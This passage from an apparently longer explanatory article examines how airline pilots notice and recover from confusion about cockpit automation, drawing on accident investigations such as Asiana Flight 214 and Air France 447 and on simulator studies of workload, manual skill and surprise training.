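Pilots also make fewer callouts when they are busy. Dekker reports a study of 19 flights in which crews left out about 15% of mode callouts. During periods that expert observers rated as high workload, crews left out 21 of 40 and did not make them later. Crews therefore often lose this safeguard when they are most likely to need it.

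Some airlines have responded by asking for callouts only when a mode change is unexpected or the phase of flight is critical, which reduces routine talk. But unexpected changes were the ones the 747 pilots most often failed to look at, so pilots would still fail to call out some of them.

A second pilot may notice what the first has missed. The FAA recommends that the monitoring pilot intervene in stages, a recommendation similar to Airbus's 2013 rules. For example, an airline's procedure might require the monitoring pilot to take control and abandon the approach after two challenges go unanswered. Such a rule gives a junior pilot clear authority to act without requiring the pilot flying to admit confusion.

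To notice what the flying pilot has missed, the monitoring pilot must be looking at something different. Eye-tracking data in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017) suggest that the monitoring pilot's attention tends to shift in parallel with the flying pilot's. Both may then miss the same instrument, so their checks are not independent.

### Detecting the loss by machine

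A machine could also check for signs of lost awareness, for instance in the operator's eye movements, brain activity or response times. Eye movements are the obvious place to start when detecting mode confusion, because a pilot who has not looked at the indicator for a new mode cannot have read it.

On the flights that Björklund and colleagues recorded, the mode changed about 43 times an hour and crews missed about two in five changes, so an alarm for every missed change would have sounded roughly 17 times an hour. Most of those missed changes were presumably harmless, so pilots would soon learn to ignore the alarm. It would also stay silent if a pilot looked at "RETARD" but did not understand what it implied.

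Even a system that looked more accurate in a laboratory could be a nuisance in a cockpit, because it would have to find a rare event among many ordinary ones. Suppose that pilots misunderstand one mode change in 100, and that the system detects nine in ten of these but also gives a false alarm for one in ten of the others. Over 1,000 mode changes, or about 23 hours of flying, it would give 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. These error rates are invented, and neither eye-tracking study tested an alarm.

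### Is the rule circular?

A rule triggered by lost awareness can help pilots who notice that they are confused, as several in Bhana's survey described, because they still need to know what to do next. The rule is circular for pilots who have not noticed, since it tells them to act on something they cannot see. The crew of Flight 1951 were in this position, with little reason to doubt their understanding until very late.

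Observable triggers let operators recognise that they have lost understanding without relying on that understanding, but these triggers often come later. On Flight 1951, the display showed "RETARD" from the beginning of the 100 seconds, but only a pilot who knew that this mode was wrong could have acted on it. A trigger based on speed would have required no understanding of the throttles, but it would have come about 70 seconds after "RETARD" appeared, because the speed fell below its target only in the last 30 seconds.

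Observable triggers can also make a crew step down automation needlessly. In an FAA example, an aircraft sinks slightly below its path and loses speed just as the wind-shear warning sounds. The flight guidance switches to escape commands, and the pilot decides not to interfere. If the airline required pilots to disconnect the automation after any deviation, this pilot would lose useful guidance at a dangerous moment. Wider deviation limits would prevent some needless step-downs but would also delay necessary ones.

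An airline can make unnecessary step-downs less disruptive by making the first step small. If a crew switch from the programmed route to heading mode and then find that nothing was wrong, they have lost little and can switch back, whereas disconnecting everything in cloud would have given them a lot of work for no reason. It seems sensible to set a lower threshold for the small step than for full manual reversion, except near the ground, where there may be no time for both steps.

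## Choosing which automation to switch off

A pilot who starts with a small step still has to choose which system to switch off. On a modern airliner, there are often several possible next steps down. Advice such as Vanderburgh's, to drop one of three levels, makes the choice look easy because it assumes that the levels of automation form a single sequence.

### Guidance and control

Four systems do most of the automatic flying. The flight management computer holds the programmed route, the flight director displays steering bars, the autopilot moves the flight controls, and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers.

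*Recommendation 16-10* (2016), advice to the FAA from the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, classes the flight management computer and the flight director as guidance because they work out the path and display it. It classes the autopilot and autothrottle as control because they act on the aircraft.

Disconnecting the autopilot leaves the guidance in place, so a confused pilot may keep following a wrong route by hand. Suppose an airliner turns left towards a wrong waypoint, and the pilot disconnects the autopilot but keeps following the flight director's bars. The aircraft will make the same wrong turn, because the bars still point to that waypoint. Selecting a heading replaces the faulty guidance, and the autopilot can stay on. But if the route is correct and the autopilot is failing to follow it, a new heading may not help, and the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot.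 A pilot who cannot tell whether the guidance or the autopilot is at fault has to replace both.

Pilots can also switch the flight director, autopilot and autothrottle on and off in different combinations. With three switches, there are eight combinations on paper. The FAA lists five of them as examples for practising manual flight:

| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What is left to the pilot |
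|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Off | Setting the thrust |
| On | Off | On | Steering, with the bars as a guide |
| On | Off | Off | Steering with the bars, and setting the thrust |
| Off | Off | On | Steering without the bars |
| Off | Off | Off | Steering without the bars, and setting the thrust |

These combinations can't be ranked in a single order. The pilot can switch off only the autothrottle and set the thrust by hand, or switch off only the autopilot and steer by hand, and neither is a level below the other. The choice of mode adds further combinations, since an autopilot that is on may be following the programmed route or just holding a heading.

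An airline could still rank the combinations by how much work they leave to the pilot, but that ranking would be a poor guide for a confused pilot. Steering by hand usually takes more attention than setting the thrust, so "autopilot off" would rank below "autothrottle off". But if the aircraft is slowing down for no apparent reason, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot has more to do and may still not have control of the thrust.

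### Why airlines gave up fixed levels

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, asked airlines about their automation policies. Several had started with rigidly defined levels of automation. After using these levels in training and on ordinary flights, the airlines concluded that the levels were based on "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", and rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination of automation suited the situation.

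The group based this finding (Finding 9 in its report) on interviews and other documents. It did not say how many airlines had made the change, or whether their pilots recovered from confusion more often afterwards. The finding is good evidence that fixed levels fit the equipment badly, but it does not show that crews do better without them.

The new policies also have a weakness. "Use the appropriate combination" requires a confused crew to make the same judgement as "use the appropriate level", an instruction the Commercial Aviation Safety Team had criticised five years earlier. A pilot who does not know what the automation is doing can at least remember "drop a level".

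Some airlines told confused pilots to switch off all the automatic flight systems until they had sorted out the situation. The working group thought this "may be too simplistic" and noted that it could conflict with some manufacturers' advice. It doubted that one answer would suit every case, and suggested that with certain designs it might be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the autothrottle on.

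The FAA followed the working group in its 2022 circular. It accepts that levels may be useful for communication, but advises airlines not to define them rigidly, except for the highest (everything on) and the lowest (everything off). These are the only two levels that every ranking would put in the same place. For the combinations in between, the FAA wants airlines to give pilots strategies that match particular situations.

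It also gives a simpler response for a pilot who selects a mode and gets something unexpected. The crew should be able to return to the previous state or disengage the system, and analyse the problem afterwards. Returning to the previous state requires no diagnosis, because pilots usually know which button they just pressed. But it works only if the surprise followed something the pilot did and the old mode is still safe at the aircraft's new position.

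### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, two months before the working group delivered its report, the pilot of a Boeing 777 disconnected the autopilot and left the autothrottle on while approaching San Francisco. The aircraft lost speed and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777, with only 33.5 hours in it. The captain monitoring the flight was acting as an instructor for the first time. Five nautical miles from the runway, they were about 400 feet too high.

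To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode in which the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude the crew have set. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing. He had apparently forgotten this, according to NTSB investigator William Bramble (reported in *AeroSafety World*). The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation raised the nose and added power to climb. About three seconds later, the pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.

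This partial step-down stopped the climb. But because the pilot had overridden the thrust levers, the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not move the levers or control the speed. The pilot flying then called for the flight directors to be off. The systems were now in these states:

| System | State | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Off | The pilot flying controlled pitch and bank by hand |
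| Pilot flying's flight director | Off | His display showed no steering bars |
| Instructor's flight director | On | Flight level change remained active |
| Autothrottle | On, in HOLD | The thrust levers stayed at idle |

The mode display showed "HOLD", with a box around it to mark a new mode. Neither captain noticed, nor did a first officer observing from the seat behind them.

Albright's case study of the accident quotes at length from the NTSB's report, including interviews with the crew. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while on. He thought that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, it would take over again as soon as the pilot let go. He also expected it to add full power automatically if the aircraft became too slow, like a protection on the Airbus A320, which he had flown before. The 777 also had a low-speed protection, but it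 did not work in HOLD.

He was not the only one at the airline to misunderstand the system. The NTSB asked four Asiana instructors what the autothrottle would do after a pilot pulled the levers back in a similar situation. Two answered correctly, one did not know, and one predicted that the levers would move forward again when the pilot released them.

The speed fell below the target of 137 knots in the last 35 seconds:

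| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | The pilot flying selects flight level change |
| 81 | 1,500 | 169 | He disconnects the autopilot; the autothrottle enters HOLD four seconds later |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The aircraft reaches its target speed with the engines still at idle |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | The speed is now below the 132-knot reference speed for landing |
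| 19 | 219 | 122 | The lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is far too low |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | A caution alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | The speed reaches its lowest point |

As on Flight 1951, the falling speed looked normal until it did not level off at its target. When the instructor said "it's low" about 16 seconds before impact, the pilot flying apparently thought the instructor meant only the height. According to Lacagnina, he pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further.

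### One switch further down

On Asiana Flight 214, also switching off the instructor's flight director would have restored automatic speed control, and the autothrottle would have held 137 knots, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The 777's autothrottle leaves HOLD and returns to speed mode if the autopilot and both flight directors are off at the same time. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Both captains said afterwards that they had done this, but the recorded data showed that the instructor's flight director had stayed on throughout.

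The clearest objection to the ladder is that switching off one system can turn another back on. On the 777, turning off the second flight director would have brought back automatic speed control, whereas a pilot who pictures automation as a ladder expects each switch-off to leave less of it running. The crew could not have learned this from Boeing's manuals, which did not mention the technique, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides from the public hearing on the accident's findings.

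The FAA's advice to return to the previous state might also have worked. Before selecting flight level change, the pilot had been using a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent. When he switched to that mode earlier in the approach, the autothrottle changed from HOLD to speed mode by itself. Selecting the descent mode again should have had the same effect, although the aircraft would still have been too high.

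He could also have disconnected the autothrottle along with the autopilot. Pilots do this in the FAA's example of an aircraft that unexpectedly adds power and pitches up, which is close to what happened here. Disconnecting the autothrottle would not have added thrust, but it would have made clear who was responsible for the speed. Bramble argued that the crew's belief in the autothrottle affected where they looked. The pilot flying took at least 24 seconds to detect the low speed, and the instructor took about 17. They might have looked sooner if they had known that nothing was controlling the speed. But the pilot flying had little practice at flying such an approach by hand, so disconnecting both systems might have caused different errors.

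As a simpler safeguard, Albright suggests keeping a hand on the thrust levers. On a Boeing, they move when the autothrottle changes the power, so the pilot can feel what it is doing. Albright believes the pilot flying did not have his hand there. If so, the crew left the autothrottle on without using the most direct way to check it.

The partial step-down was only one cause of the accident. The crew had already mismanaged the descent, and they should have abandoned the landing at 500 feet because the aircraft was descending too fast with too little thrust. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reported that Asiana blamed both its pilots and the autothrottle, while Boeing blamed only the pilots. The NTSB put the crew's errors first but listed the automation's complexity, which Boeing and Asiana had inadequately described, as a contributing factor.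 KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the autothrottle.

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to tell its 777 pilots to turn off both flight directors after disconnecting the autopilot on a visual approach, unless they were following the command bars. This gives pilots a combination of settings with known behaviour, so they don't have to work out the effect of each switch during the approach.

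### When adding automation is the better recovery

Stepping down makes sense when a pilot has lost track of the automation, but pilots can also lose track of the aircraft itself. In cloud, with no visible horizon, a pilot's sense of balance can suggest level flight while the aircraft is banking, which is called spatial disorientation. The autopilot uses the aircraft's sensors and is not subject to this illusion, so a disoriented pilot may do better to engage it than to fly by hand. Deener's advice to a pilot who accidentally enters cloud follows this reasoning.

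A pilot who engages an automated system has to do so early. The FAA advises against engaging one when the aircraft is already in an upset (outside its normal range of attitudes or speeds) or when a known fault could affect control. The accident at Douala showed that the pilot also has to check that the system has engaged.

The FAA makes an exception for aircraft with a system built specifically to recover from upsets. Some light aircraft, for example, have a button that makes the autopilot return the aircraft to level flight. The FAA wants crews to train thoroughly on any such system, so that they can recognise when it is not working and recover by hand before the situation gets worse.

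Automatic terrain recovery goes further, because the pilot does not have to activate it. The F-16 fighter has a system that predicts a collision with the ground and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not react in time, so it can help even a pilot who has noticed nothing. The low-speed protection on the 777 had a similar purpose. NTSB staff estimated that it would probably have added thrust about 20 seconds before impact if it had worked in HOLD, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. At that point the aircraft was still more than 200 feet up.

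Pilots can come to dangerously rely on such protection when it is not available. Simulator instructors gave the working group an example involving the system that warns of other aircraft and gives instructions for avoiding them. In one exercise, the crew had to set it to give warnings without instructions. They often left it that way, and when another aircraft approached in a later exercise, they commonly took no avoiding action, even if they could see it. The instructors thought that training had taught these pilots to wait for the instruction. This is an informal observation, not an experiment, but the Asiana captain made a similar mistake when he trusted a protection that his own actions had disabled.

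A pilot should therefore work out what has become confusing before choosing more or less automation. If the aircraft is flying normally but the pilot can't make sense of its modes, less automation will probably help. If the modes are clear but the pilot's own senses contradict the instruments, the autopilot is the safer choice. A pilot who doubts both the modes and their own senses has no good option without a recovery system, and has to fly by the basic instruments or hand over to the other pilot.

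### Partial or complete disengagement

When less automation is the right choice, the crew still have to decide how much to switch off. They have three main options:

| Response | What it preserves | Main risk | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous mode | All the automatic control, with little extra work | The old mode may no longer suit the aircraft's position | A selection has just produced a surprise, and the aircraft is safe |
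| Replace or switch off one part | Automatic control of everything else | The remaining systems may behave differently from what the pilot expects | The crew can see which part is wrong and know how the rest will behave |
| Full manual reversion | Clear responsibility, since the pilot controls everything | A sudden increase in work, and the loss of useful guidance or protection | The aircraft is in immediate danger, or the crew cannot tell which part is wrong |

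The official advice differs mainly on how readily crews should revert fully to manual control. The European Helicopter Safety Team recommended doing so without delay, while the Commercial Aviation Safety Team treats it as something a crew may eventually have to do. None of these organisations cites a trial comparing crews who stepped down partly with crews who stepped down completely, so the advice rests on accidents, incidents and expert judgement.

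The accidents suggest that some partial step-downs are riskier than others. Changing from the programmed route to a heading is relatively safe because it affects only the aircraft's direction, and the automation can keep controlling height and speed. Dividing pitch and thrust between the pilot and the automation is riskier because both affect speed. If the pilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows down unless thrust increases. On the 777, the automation controls speed with thrust in some modes and with pitch in others. When the Asiana captain disconnected the autopilot in flight level change, he took over pitch, which had been controlling the speed, and the autothrottle did not start controlling it instead.

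The crew could still leave the autothrottle on, as the working group suggested. In speed mode, the 777's autothrottle would have held the target speed while the pilot flew by hand. But a pilot needs to know that the autothrottle is in that mode, and the "on" switch does not show this. After any partial step-down, the crew could name who or what is controlling direction, height and speed, and check each answer against the mode display. If they cannot tell what is controlling speed, the pilot should take over the thrust as well.

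This check takes a few seconds and some knowledge of the aircraft, so it is of little use close to the ground. It also doesn't replace working out the safe combinations in advance. The FAA recommends that airlines write guidance for each type of aircraft, and the Asiana captain's experience supports this, since he expected a 777 to have the same protections as an A320.

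## Workload, surprise and faded skill when the operator takes over

A pilot who switches off a system has to start doing its work immediately, but any relief from trying to understand it may come later or not at all. Suppose a crew in a busy descent cannot work out why their aircraft has levelled off. The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot, and now has to hold pitch and bank by hand and watch height and speed more closely. This replaces the work of understanding the autopilot only if she stops thinking about it or leaves it to the other pilot. If she keeps puzzling over it while she flies, the step-down has made her overload worse.

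### How much work each step adds

In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior* (2022), Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues measured how pilots' workload changed with the level of automation. Twenty Airbus A320 pilots flew approaches to Toulouse in a full-flight simulator, always with the autopilot off. They flew one approach with the flight director's steering bars and automatic thrust, one with only the bars, and one with neither. They rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

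The average workload score rose from 24 with both systems on to 44 without automatic thrust, and to 86 without either, so the second step down added much more workload than the first. With neither system, the pilots also strayed significantly further from the approach path, and five of the 20 had to abandon the landing because the approach was unstable. The reported statistics suggest that only nine pilots' ratings went into the workload comparison, so the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. The pilots also knew beforehand which systems would be off, so the scores reflect the workload of the flying itself, without any surprise or unfinished diagnosis.

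Without automatic thrust, the flying pilots also spent more time looking at the speed and engine instruments. Without the steering bars as well, they looked longer and more often at the indicators of how far they were from the path, and less at the speed. The monitoring pilots' gaze hardly changed between the three conditions, so nobody made up for the flying pilots' reduced attention to speed. Poor scanning seems to be associated with worse manual flying. In *Improving Airline Pilots’ Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance through Training* (2021), pilots who failed to stabilise a manual approach looked at some instruments too much or too little.

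A small step down in automation may add little workload during cruise. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) reports that 24 cadet pilots reacted significantly faster with automatic thrust off than in fully automated flight. Recordings of their brain activity suggested they were also more alert, and their mental workload did not rise significantly. This is encouraging for a pilot who steps down early, while there is little else to do.

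### Hand control and thinking skills

Lack of practice can make the added work harder. Bainbridge expected operators to lose both manual skill and knowledge of the process. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested the two separately in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots first followed a programmed route in a simulator with different systems turned on. The researchers counted a speed error whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed. About every two minutes, they asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or something else.

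| How the pilot flew | Thoughts unrelated to the flight | Speed errors on arrival | Speed errors after abandoning the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on | 20.0% | 4 of 48 | Not tested |
| By hand, with flight director and autothrottle on | 11.7% | 11 of 48 | 12 of 32 |
| By hand, without the flight director | 6.9% | 7 of 48 | 2 of 32 |

Casner and colleagues judged that the pilots' hand control was mostly intact, if a little rusty. The differences on arrival could be due to chance. But after abandoning the landing, when a crew has a lot to do quickly, the pilots made significantly more speed errors with the flight director and autothrottle on than without the flight director. From similar errors on arrival, they suspected that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when they use it without the autopilot. The Asiana captain had trouble with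 the same division of work. On the steadier approaches to Toulouse, pilots had the lowest workload of the three conditions when they flew by hand with automatic thrust. This combination may therefore be easy to manage on a stable approach but risky in a hurried climb.

The table also shows a benefit of stepping down, which is that pilots' minds wandered less when they had more to do.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, and the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned this in their early training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. Most of the trouble came afterwards, when they had to keep track of their position and of what to do next:

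- Four pilots did not set the final approach course printed on their chart.
- Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, by two nautical miles or more.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude.
- Six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

Four pilots also failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

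Navigation errors were more common among pilots whose thoughts wandered more often (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate without it. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if some pilots were simply less attentive at everything. The researchers had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

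The test was also harder than many real step-downs. A pilot who switches from the programmed route to heading mode may still have a map display, and has a colleague who can point out mistakes, but the copilot in the experiment worked for the researchers and gave no advice. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), John Hansman of MIT called 16 pilots a reasonable number for such expensive simulator work.

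Other evidence suggests that hand-flying skill also fades. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Casner's pilots may have kept enough skill to stay within fairly wide limits while losing some of the precision that Haslbeck and Hoermann measured. For a confused pilot, staying within those limits is probably enough, and knowing where the aircraft is going matters more.

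### When the instruments are wrong

Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots false instrument readings and disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. When the altimeter was faulty, every pilot said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and strayed from their altitude.

The hardest fault affected every airspeed indicator. All 16 pilots noticed it, and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, indicating that the wings were close to losing lift. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, and only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they solved the problem, while the others had between four and 13. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better.

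In 2009, a similar fault forced the crew of Air France Flight 447 to take over. The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected within seconds, and the flight controls lost their usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, which left two copilots in control. The one flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

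The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its final report (2012) that the crew had never recognised the stall. It considered surprise an important reason for their early mistakes. The false airspeed readings lasted less than a minute, but the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

Flight 447, sometimes cited as an argument against relying on automation, provides little evidence about stepping down in stages. The crew did not choose when to take over or which systems to turn off, and they had no time to prepare. The accident does show how badly a sudden transfer can go, which is a reason to step down before the automation disconnects on its own.

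A gradual reduction may not have been possible on Flight 447. An intermediate level of automation helps only if it still works, and the autopilot had disconnected because the airspeed readings were no longer reliable. The Airbus procedure for this fault requires the pilot flying to turn off the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight directors, and then set a known pitch and thrust. The autopilot and automatic thrust were already off, but the crew left the flight directors on, and the steering bars disappeared and came back several times. The BEA thought the bars might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

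### Does less automation help when it fails?

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) presents a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues of experiments outside the cockpit that varied the degree of automation. The degree depends on what kind of task the machine does and how much of it. For example, a collision-avoidance system that displays nearby aircraft has a low degree of automation, and one that orders the pilot to climb has a high degree.

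With a higher degree of automation, people performed better while the system worked and worse when it failed. The lumberjack in the title refers to this pattern, because taller trees fall harder. People also had less situational awareness at higher degrees of automation, though this effect was weak. Wickens cautions that the link between lower awareness and worse performance during failures may not be causal.

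One of Wickens's own experiments shows how this happens. People moved a simulated robot arm around obstacles by hand, with a guidance line to follow, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. The automation worked correctly for six trials. On the seventh, the line led into a table. People using the autopilot had the best results until then, but they dealt worst with the failure. The guidance line had improved routine performance and did very little harm when it was wrong.

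This favours intermediate levels of automation, but the experiments do not directly test a step-down, because participants are already working at a particular level when the automation fails. Someone who has been following a guidance line has been moving the arm all along and knows where it is. A pilot who drops to heading mode after two hours of watching the programmed route gets an intermediate level of control without that recent experience. Intermediate automation might therefore help less when operators step down to it than when they have been using it all along, and the meta-analysis does not measure the difference.

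Wickens also points out that lowering the degree of automation gives up some of its benefits. An alternative is to show people more of what the automation is doing. In a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience, a side view of the aircraft's altitudes greatly reduced the harm the first time an automated adviser gave a bad instruction. Such a display might spare an operator some step-downs, but it has to be in place before the trouble starts.

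### Crews under surprise

The European research project Man4Gen studied how airline crews cope with unexpected events. Its *Final Report Summary*, published on CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes simulator flights in which crews' workload and stress rose during surprising phases while their awareness fell. These measures came from questionnaires, and the correlation does not establish causation. The combination is still bad for anyone taking over, because they have more work to do when they understand the situation least.

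In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues analysed two of these experiments. In the first, 12 crews flying a Boeing 747 had to abandon a landing when the wind changed. As they climbed away, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading. Then birds struck the aircraft, stopping one engine and damaging two others.

The autopilot failure was a minor problem. Three crews had already switched the autopilot off, and the rest discovered the fault fairly quickly. Taking over by hand was manageable when the crew could see what had failed and had one obvious thing to do. One of the crews flying by hand later switched the autopilot on to reduce their workload and checked that it was working. Two other crews disconnected it and never reconsidered, probably because they no longer trusted it.

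Crews had more trouble with the engines. Airline industry experts scored each crew on the share of desirable actions they completed. Woltjer and colleagues looked closely at nine crews from the higher and lower ends of the scale, and found that the better crews generally made time for themselves. One crew acted immediately, with little evaluation, and turned early towards the runway, which left them short of time. They scored 14% for handling the engines and 13% for the second approach. Another crew discussed the engines at length without acting, and scored 29% on that task. The crew with the best engine score (71%) alternated between evaluating and acting, and scored 75% on the second approach.

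Some automation failures require almost no manual control from the operator. Alongside Man4Gen, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, gave ten A330 crews a fuel leak hidden behind a failure of the automatic fuel management. The crews had to find the leak by reasoning about tanks, pipes and quantities that a computer normally manages, and more hand-flying practice would not have helped them do this. They concluded that better knowledge of the system and its procedures, with a suitable level of trust in the automation, could improve performance significantly.

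### Training for surprise

Training for surprise usually teaches some form of "pause, observe, then act". The Man4Gen team wrote a longer version for situations that no checklist covers:

1. Stabilise the flight path.
2. Deal with immediate threats.
3. Make a short-term plan.
4. Identify the situation.
5. Take the appropriate actions.
6. Make a long-term plan.

Diagnosis comes fourth because the team wanted to demand little thought from the pilots at first and more as they calmed down. This order also addresses the problem of pilots trying to understand the autopilot while flying by hand, because it allows them to put off the diagnosis.

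The team tried the procedure in simulators and planned to compare trained crews with similar untrained crews. They concluded, in general terms, that training and procedures can prepare crews for unexpected events. They had not shown that practising a skill such as problem-solving in one surprising scenario improves it in others.

A pause also uses up time. On Asiana Flight 214, a ten-second pause to observe would have used more than a quarter of the time left once the aircraft had slowed to its target speed. When the ground is that close, "Stabilise the flight path" has to come before any pause.

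At higher altitude, assessing the wider situation early may save time. In the second Man4Gen experiment, A330 crews had engine trouble, a lightning strike and unreliable automatic thrust while a storm approached their departure airport, Amsterdam. The higher-scoring crews gathered information about the wider situation early and took considerably less time to decide where to land. Lower-scoring crews tended to get stuck on immediate tasks or rush into a decision. This result is partly built into the scores, because the experts gave crews credit for not landing at Amsterdam.

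The training takes simulator time, which is expensive. Crews need a different scenario each time, or they may memorise the answer. The Man4Gen team hoped a desktop exercise could replace some of the simulator sessions used to assess crews.

### Keeping manual skill

Airlines can reduce this handicap by having pilots practise beforehand. The FAA recommends that airlines encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps an entire flight. The captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience and condition. Pilots on long flights with relief crews may get few chances to fly, so the FAA wants airlines to give them regular time at the controls. This fits Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding about long-haul pilots.

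The FAA also recommends simulator exercises that pilots do not expect. Its example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without a flight director, automatic thrust or help from a controller. The pilot has to plan the descent as well as steer, and so practices some of the thinking that Casner's pilots found hard.

Allowing pilots to practise flying by hand may not be enough to get them to do it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid manual flying because they fear triggering an alert in the airline's flight-data monitoring. At one large airline, 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. An airline that wants its pilots to practise must therefore be careful how it responds to small deviations.

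The FAA advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on validated scientific evidence". A quota would be easy to check, but one hour of hand-flying can exercise very different skills from another. In Casner's survey, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two also turned the flight director off. Behrend and Lafargue (2019) found that where pilots look and how they act differ when the flight director is on, and concluded that flying with it on cannot replace practice without it. An hours quota would count both kinds of flying equally, and pilots could meet it without ever having to work out where they were.

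## How long awareness takes to return, and when to switch automation back on

A pilot can fly steadily by hand without knowing why the autopilot turned the wrong way. The procedure assumes that doing more of the work will restore the pilot's understanding before something goes wrong. Most tests of this assumption have used volunteers in desktop flight simulations, and most of the timing data come from drivers taking over automated cars.

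### Ten minutes of manual work

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) came closest to testing the idea directly. Participants worked on a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while the automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. In the middle of the second session, the researchers had one group do the engine task by hand for 10 minutes, then automated it again. In a second group, only participants who had been missing too many failures did the same. For the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

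After the 10-minute manual period, both groups that had done the task by hand detected significantly more automation failures than before. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) gives figures from what appears to be the same experiment. The 18 participants were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught about 35% of the failures. In the first 10 minutes after the manual period, those two groups caught about 60%, and the control group caught about 30%.

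The advantage shrank over the remaining half hour, about as fast as detection had declined at the start. When the researchers gave the task back to another group of non-pilots twice, half an hour apart, detection stayed above its original level. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual period, although they had caught more failures to begin with.

The detection rate doubled after 10 minutes of manual work, which is a large improvement for so little time. But the participants knew throughout what the automation was supposed to do, and every malfunction meant the same thing and needed the same kind of response. They had to pay attention to the gauges, but they didn't have to work out why something had happened or what would happen next. The result is therefore good evidence that manual work restores perception, the first level of situational awareness, and weaker evidence about the other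 two levels. The manual period also gave people practice at spotting malfunctions and a change from a dull routine, and either might explain part of the improvement. Everyone who did the task by hand did it for 10 minutes, so we can't tell whether two minutes would have been enough.

An earlier experiment suggests that some people need longer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults back up the same kind of engine automation. For one group, the automation always caught the same share of malfunctions. For the other, its reliability changed every 10 minutes, and this group soon became much better at catching the malfunctions the automation missed. The researchers then shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to do all the detecting. The group used to constant reliability improved but did not catch up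 with the other group. The shutdown simulated a complete failure, so participants did not choose when it happened, unlike a pilot who steps down automation.

### Switching back and forth

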